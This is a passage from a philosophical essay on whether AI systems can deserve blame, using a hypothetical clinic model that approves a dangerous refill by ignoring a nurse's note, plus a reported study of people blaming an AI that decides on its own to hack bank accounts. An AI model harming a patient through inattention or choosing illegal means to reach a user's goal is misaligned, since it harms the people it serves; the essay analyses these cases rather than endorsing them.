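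She supports the argument by predicting that algorithms will follow proxies for moral reasons and make mistakes in new situations. For example, a robot that avoids making people cry might refuse to vaccinate children. This is a fair worry about a system that follows a list of rules, but a modern language model would have no trouble with that example. A zombie by definition makes no more moral mistakes than we do, so the case against zombies has to rest only on their not caring.

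*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* connects consciousness with blame more directly, arguing that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. This is persuasive if the purpose of censure is to make someone feel ashamed. But if the purpose is to get her to see what she did wrong, shame may be only how people usually react when they see it.

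In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. MINT Lab's summary of a related article lists the capacities she considers central: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She holds that a non-conscious being could have all of them. She and Véliz differ most over moral understanding. Semler's other supervisor, Alison Hills, has described it as a set of abilities, such as explaining why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. These abilities don't obviously require feeling. Véliz could answer that someone who has them all but doesn't care still fails to understand that pain matters.

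Semler's view gives little support for treating the refill system as a target of blame. She argues that the AI systems she examined lack mental states, and so can't act intentionally, and that they have only minimal moral competence. Her judgment about competence may become outdated sooner than her argument about consciousness. She also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for those acts, so an agent could do wrong without being to blame. But on her view, the acts of existing systems can't even be morally wrong.

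In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler argues that a non-conscious moral agent would differ from people in its moral status and emotional life, and that this is a reason to require human beings to make certain decisions. For example, a clinic might accept that its system is a moral agent and still want a person to tell a patient that she can't have her drug.

In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that non-conscious machines could be appropriate objects of some of Strawson's reactive attitudes. If an artificial system is functionally sophisticated enough, he argues, it could be appropriate to love it, and it could deserve moral concern. This would undermine the claim that reactive attitudes always require a conscious target. It would not show that resentment is appropriate, because we love babies without blaming them.

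### What criticism could change

Even if the refill system can't deserve blame, blaming it might be useful. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) separate the question of whether AI systems deserve blame from the question of whether blaming them has a point. They don't expect blame to work as retribution, because they reject the idea that it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer and don't see how blame could make current systems suffer. But blame has other functions, including changing its target's future behavior. They argue that if blame can still serve enough of these functions, we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh that one.

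Pereboom's account of blame without basic desert is also forward-looking. We ask the wrongdoer why she did it. If she has no good answer, we try to get her to see that it was wrong, in order to protect others, repair the relationship and help her become better. Blame can achieve these aims only if the criticism has some effect on her, and for a language model the effect depends on where the criticism goes.

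**The refill system has frozen weights and no memory**, so criticism can't improve it. If someone at the clinic typed in an account of the harm, the model might reply with a fluent apology and a promise to read nurses' notes, but it would approve the refill again if the same record came in a minute later. The criticism might still help the patient or the staff. We might forgive a pharmacist with severe amnesia for repeating a mistake in this way, but we wouldn't leave her in charge of prescriptions.

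**Criticism that stays in the context.** The clinic could save the criticism and include it with every later request. If *c* is the saved text, the output for a record *x* becomes π(*x* + *c*). The weights stay the same, but if the agent is the whole system, including its memory, the agent has changed.

Suppose the clinic tries out different messages on 100 old records with a danger only in the note and 100 safe ones. The results might look like this:

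| Saved message | Refusals, dangerous records | Refusals, safe records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2 |
| "You harmed a patient by ignoring the nurse's note. You should have read it." | 74 | 6 |
| "Read the nurse's note before deciding." | 75 | 6 |
| "What you did was disgraceful." | 31 | 29 |
| "You were wrong to listen to the nurse. Ignore notes." | 3 | 1 |

The specific reproach works, but a plain instruction works just as well, so the blame adds nothing. Anger that doesn't say what was wrong makes the system refuse more requests of every kind. The last row is the strongest evidence against treating the system as a target of blame, because the system accepts a bad criticism as readily as a good one. Pereboom wants the wrongdoer to recognise a reason, and this system would only be obeying. If it had objected to the last message and pointed out that the note contained the warning, that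 would have been good evidence that it could take part in the kind of exchange Watson and Pereboom describe.

The developer could retrain the system by adding the patient's record to the training data, with "refuse" as the correct decision, along with many similar records. This might produce the biggest and most lasting improvement. But retraining requires only records labelled with the correct decisions, and the update would be the same if nobody had ever criticised the system. In Strawson's terms, retraining is treatment, and it makes the system responsible only in something like Schlick's weak sense.

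A developer could bring retraining closer to what Pereboom has in mind. The system would first read the criticism and say which parts it accepts, and the developer would then train it only on the changes it had accepted for good reasons. The system's own assessment would then affect what it became. Somebody would still have to decide which reasons were good and check that the system wasn't agreeing just to please the critic.

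## Moving from the act to the harm and to the people involved

Even if the system is responsible for approving the refill, it might not be responsible for the injury that followed. It might have had no way to foresee the injury, or the approval might not have caused it. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Beckers gives an example of a wrong act that doesn't cause the harm. Two assassins shoot at the same victim, and one misses because the other's bullet has already made the victim collapse. The assassin who missed did something terrible, but he didn't cause the death.

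### Steering towards the same result

It is harder to say what caused a result that would have come about anyway. Whittle discusses two cases from Sartorio's book in which Ryder can't stop his runaway horse but can steer it. He believes that only one of the roads ahead leads to Rome, and he takes it because he hates Romans. The horse hurts some of them. In the first case, Ryder is right about the roads. In the second, all the roads lead to Rome, so the horse would have hurt Romans whichever way he steered. Ryder seems responsible for the injuries only in the first case, where another road would have avoided them.

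This is awkward for Sartorio, who thinks responsibility depends on actual causes, because Ryder makes the same decision for the same reasons in both versions. She answers that what his steering causes depends partly on facts outside the process that connects the steering to the injuries. Franklin describes her comparison with a train that reaches the same station on either track, so flipping the switch doesn't cause its arrival there. If the original track led to a different station, the same flip would cause the arrival. Likewise, Ryder's steering causes the injuries only if another road led away from Rome.

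Bad intentions don't change this. In *A good cause*, Sartorio (2023) imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley to make sure it kills a person trapped ahead, although the two tracks rejoin before they reach the victim. She thinks he is responsible for trying to cause the death but not for the death itself.

Whittle and Franklin both think this argument could undermine Frankfurt cases. If Ryder's steering doesn't cause the result because the result was inevitable, then Frank's reasons might not cause his choice either, since the neuroscientist made that choice inevitable. Sartorio can again reply by pointing to the threat that the neuroscientist would have had to cancel, since nothing similar seems to threaten the train's arrival on either track.

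The clinic's rule for urgent patients raises the same question, because the pharmacy would have received an approval even if the model had refused. A refusal would have threatened the approval until the rule overturned the refusal, so on Sartorio's view the model's decision is more like Frank's choice than like the switched train, and therefore caused the harm.

But Sartorio's separate treatment of omissions raises a problem here, as it did for the approval itself. In *A good cause*, a swimmer is too lazy to rescue a drowning child and doesn't know that sharks would have stopped him. Sartorio thinks the swimmer's failure to try didn't cause the child's death. If we describe the model's decision as a failure to protect the patient, it looks much like the swimmer's failure, and so, under that description, it didn't cause the harm. Without the rule, this problem wouldn't arise, because a refusal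 would have kept the drug from the patient.

### A definition with causes and probabilities

Beckers uses structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. In the refill case, let *M* be 1 if the model approves, *R* be 1 if the rule overturns a refusal, *P* be 1 if the pharmacy receives an approval, *D* be 1 if the drug is dangerous for this patient, and *H* be 1 if it harms her. Each variable is otherwise 0. For an urgent patient:

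- *R* = 1 if *M* = 0
- *P* = 1 if *M* = 1 or *R* = 1
- *H* = 1 if *P* = 1 and *D* = 1

To work out what would have happened if the model had refused, we set *M* to 0 and recalculate everything else. *R* becomes 1, so *P* and *H* are still 1.

Beckers proposes that an agent with control over its act is responsible for an outcome if it meets two conditions:

1. The act caused the outcome. This means that it led to the outcome along a chain in which each link was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the next. Some alternative act must also not have led to the outcome along that chain or any part of it.
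2. The agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Failing that, it believed that some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

The approval led to the harm through *P*. A refusal would also have led to the harm, but by a different and longer chain, through *R* and then *P*. The approval therefore caused the harm, despite the rule.

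This result depends on which variables we choose. If each of the train's two tracks has its own variable, Beckers's definition implies that switching the train causes its arrival, because the alternative chain runs through the other track. If a single variable represents which track the train takes, switching the train doesn't cause its arrival, because it arrives whatever the variable's value. So we have to decide how to describe the tracks before we can use the definition to judge whether Sartorio is right about the train.

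Beckers developed the second condition by comparing two earlier approaches. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees ask whether the agent failed to minimise the probability that it would cause the outcome, while Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner ask whether it failed to minimise the probability that the outcome would occur.

Each approach has trouble with a different example. In a firing squad of ten, each member may be certain that the others will shoot, and so think that his own shot doesn't make the death more likely. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach, nobody is then responsible. The difficult case for Braham and van Hees is an assassin who can guarantee an explosion by turning on a switch. If he leaves it off, he thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague's switch will set off the bomb. Because of the way the bomb is wired, he has a 40% chance of causing the explosion if he turns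 his switch on and a 60% chance if he leaves it off. Turning it on therefore makes him less likely to cause the explosion but raises its probability from 60% to 100%. For this reason, Beckers puts the probability of the outcome first and considers the probability of causing it only to break ties.

He also defines a degree of responsibility. Let *a* be the act and *b* the best alternative, meaning the one that makes the outcome least likely and, among equals, makes the agent least likely to cause it. For a responsible agent, the degree is

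*d* = [Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *b*)] + α × max(0, Pr(*a* causes outcome) − Pr(*b* causes outcome)).

The probabilities are the agent's own, from before it acted, and α sets how much the second difference counts.

Suppose the refill system assigns a 10% probability to the drug harming this patient and zero probability to anything else causing the same harm. Let α be 0.5.

| | No rule | Rule in place, and the system knows about it |
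|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm if it approves | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of harm if it refuses | 0 | 0.10 |
| Chance that approving causes the harm | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance that refusing causes the harm | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |

The rule cuts the system's responsibility to a third, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach would reduce it to zero. But the rule has this effect only if the system knows about it. If nobody told the system, its own probabilities are those in the first column, and its degree of responsibility is 0.15 even though the rule was in place.

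The same feature causes a problem for negligence. If the system had read the nurse's note and put the risk at 90%, its degree without the rule would have been 1.35, nine times as high. So on this definition, an agent can become less responsible for a harm by paying less attention. A better definition might use the probabilities the agent should have had, but then someone would have to say what a system like this should have noticed. It is also doubtful that the refill system assigns any probability to harm, since its score for "approve" is a score for a word rather than for an outcome.

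### What the definition leaves out

Beckers deliberately requires only a minimal kind of agency. He counts an AI system as having control over any action that results from the correct operation of its program, so his definition doesn't test whether the system responds to reasons or which absent reasons led it to act. The definition also leaves out how the system got its weights and whether it can understand a moral demand. The other clinic's system, which would have approved this refill whatever dangers the record contained, gets the same degree of responsibility if it assigns the same probabilities.

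Beckers wouldn't call this a mistake, because he treats responsibility as a weaker notion that comes before blame. He says a definition of blame would also have to account for how bad the outcome was, whether it prevented something worse, and how burdensome it would have been for the agent to act differently. A compatibilist could still test the system's control in some other way, then use his definition to get from the act to the harm.

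### Is anybody left to blame?

If the system fails those other tests, it isn't responsible for the harm, and perhaps nobody else is either. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. Developers and users can't fully control or predict what a learning system will do, so it may be unfair to blame them for the harm it causes. Matthias thought such gaps threatened both society's moral framework and the basis of legal liability.

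*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge volume on AI, distinguishes a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible, from the problem of many hands. The capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in 1987, which killed nearly 200 people, is an example of many hands. A crew member had gone to sleep and left doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Many people were responsible, and the difficulty was to work out how much each of them was responsible for. The chapter argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap.

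The refill case looks more like the ferry. If the clinic installed the system without checking whether it could read nurses' notes, the clinic was careless, whatever we think of the system. The clinic also wrote a rule that could override a correct refusal, and it could have seen the danger without predicting a neural network's behaviour. There would be a responsibility gap only if everyone had taken reasonable care and the system had still harmed the patient.

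Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that such gaps exist but denies that artificial agents threaten anything we should want to keep. Blame is supposed to encourage good behaviour and get people to repair the harm they do. Gogoshin argues that our practices of blame often do this badly, and that we can achieve both aims without them. One example, from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is Toyota. When the company punished workers for mistakes, the workers hid their mistakes, and small faults became large ones. After it began to treat reported mistakes as useful information about the whole process, its cars greatly improved in quality.

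That is a good reason for the clinic not to start by looking for a nurse to sack. It supports the wider claim less well, because a company can stop punishing its workers without showing that none of them was ever to blame. Gogoshin also wants those with a legitimate stake in a system to approve its use beforehand, knowing how often it makes errors. This seems sensible, but if the clinic hid the error rate from its patients, they would surely have a complaint that improving the process wouldn't resolve.

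### Too many people to answer for it

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI gives us too much responsibility rather than too little. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best.

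Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm, even if they weren't at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and were obliged to guard against harm of that kind. In the refill case, the developer, the clinic's managers and probably the nurse would all be answerable, even if the nurse did what her training required. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is practical, since we can't demand answers from everyone involved and it would be arbitrary to pick out a few.

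This doesn't quite refute Matthias, who was worried about blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harms they contributed to, it isn't clear what we would still need blame for. The patient might still see a need for it if the clinic answered that it had known about the fault for a year. Kiener does allow for blame when someone's answers reveal that they were at fault.

His view has an odd result for the forced-approval rule. He says that a backup that never acts doesn't cause the outcome, so its maker isn't answerable for that outcome. The clinic would then be answerable for installing the system, but not for the rule. In *A good cause*, Sartorio discusses a similar case in which a man called Sharky releases sharks just as the lazy swimmer decides not to try to save a child. The swimmer's failure to try made no difference because the sharks would have stopped him, and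 the sharks did nothing because he never entered the water. Neither man individually caused the death, yet the child would have lived if both had behaved decently.

Sartorio's solution is that the child died because *either* the swimmer didn't try *or* Sharky released the sharks. This either-or fact caused, or at least explains, the death, even though neither half does so alone. Anyone who finds that too strange could consider Sartorio's more radical claim, in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, that a person can be responsible for an outcome they didn't cause. On either view, if the model's decision was a failure to protect the patient, the clinic can't dismiss its rule as irrelevant just because the rule never ran.

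### Responsibility is not a pie

If an AI system is responsible for what it does, its developers are not necessarily less responsible, though they might welcome the idea because they expect to be. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal, each is fully responsible for the death and cannot use the other as an excuse.

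Beckers's degrees work the same way. They needn't add up to 1, because each one compares what an agent did with what that agent could have done instead. To calculate the clinic's degree, we would ask how much the clinic thought testing the system on nurses' notes would have reduced the risk. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the system is itself responsible.

A clinic may need fewer checks on an experienced pharmacist than on new software because she is good at her job. The difference doesn't show that a manager bears less responsibility when a subordinate is also responsible. If the pharmacist were equally blameworthy but made more mistakes, the clinic would have to check her work more often. What the clinic owes its patients therefore depends on how reliable the system is, and being able to blame an unreliable system doesn't make it safer to install.

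### How people share out blame

Most people probably don't think about responsibility in Zimmerman's way. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated how much each party caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so a high score for one party didn't require a low score for another.

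In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI only to make money and an AI that decided to do it by hacking. They rated the AI as more of a cause than the user, by 80.4 to 42.2. The second study gave three versions of the story to groups of just over 50 people. The table shows the average ratings.

| Story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
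| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The third study swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human for money and the human decided to hack. People gave the human a blame rating of almost 94, about 20 points more than they had given an AI for the same decision.

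The fourth study added a developer. In the version where the AI decided to hack, the developer had skipped the security tests. Participants saw the developer as about as much of a cause as the AI. Compared with people whose story didn't mention a developer, they rated the AI about the same but the user significantly lower.

In the fifth study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's rating as a cause fell from 50.9 to 25.0 and the blame rating fell from 49.7 to 28.2, even though the user had done the same thing as before.

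The description of the software much more likely changed how people attributed the losses than how responsible the user was. If these ratings measured responsibility, a user could halve their part in a crime by describing the software in more detail. Participants gave the AI a blame score because the survey included that question. Carro and Lagnado present their work as descriptive, and they didn't set out to test whether the AI met any condition for deserving blame.

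Attributions still matter in practice, because courts often rely on common sense about causes. The refill case resembles the story in which the user sets a harmless goal and the AI chooses the means. A jury might therefore blame the system more than the clinic, and might blame the clinic even less if its lawyers described the software one component at a time. The clinic would have the same duty to check that the system could read a nurse's note, however its lawyers described the software.
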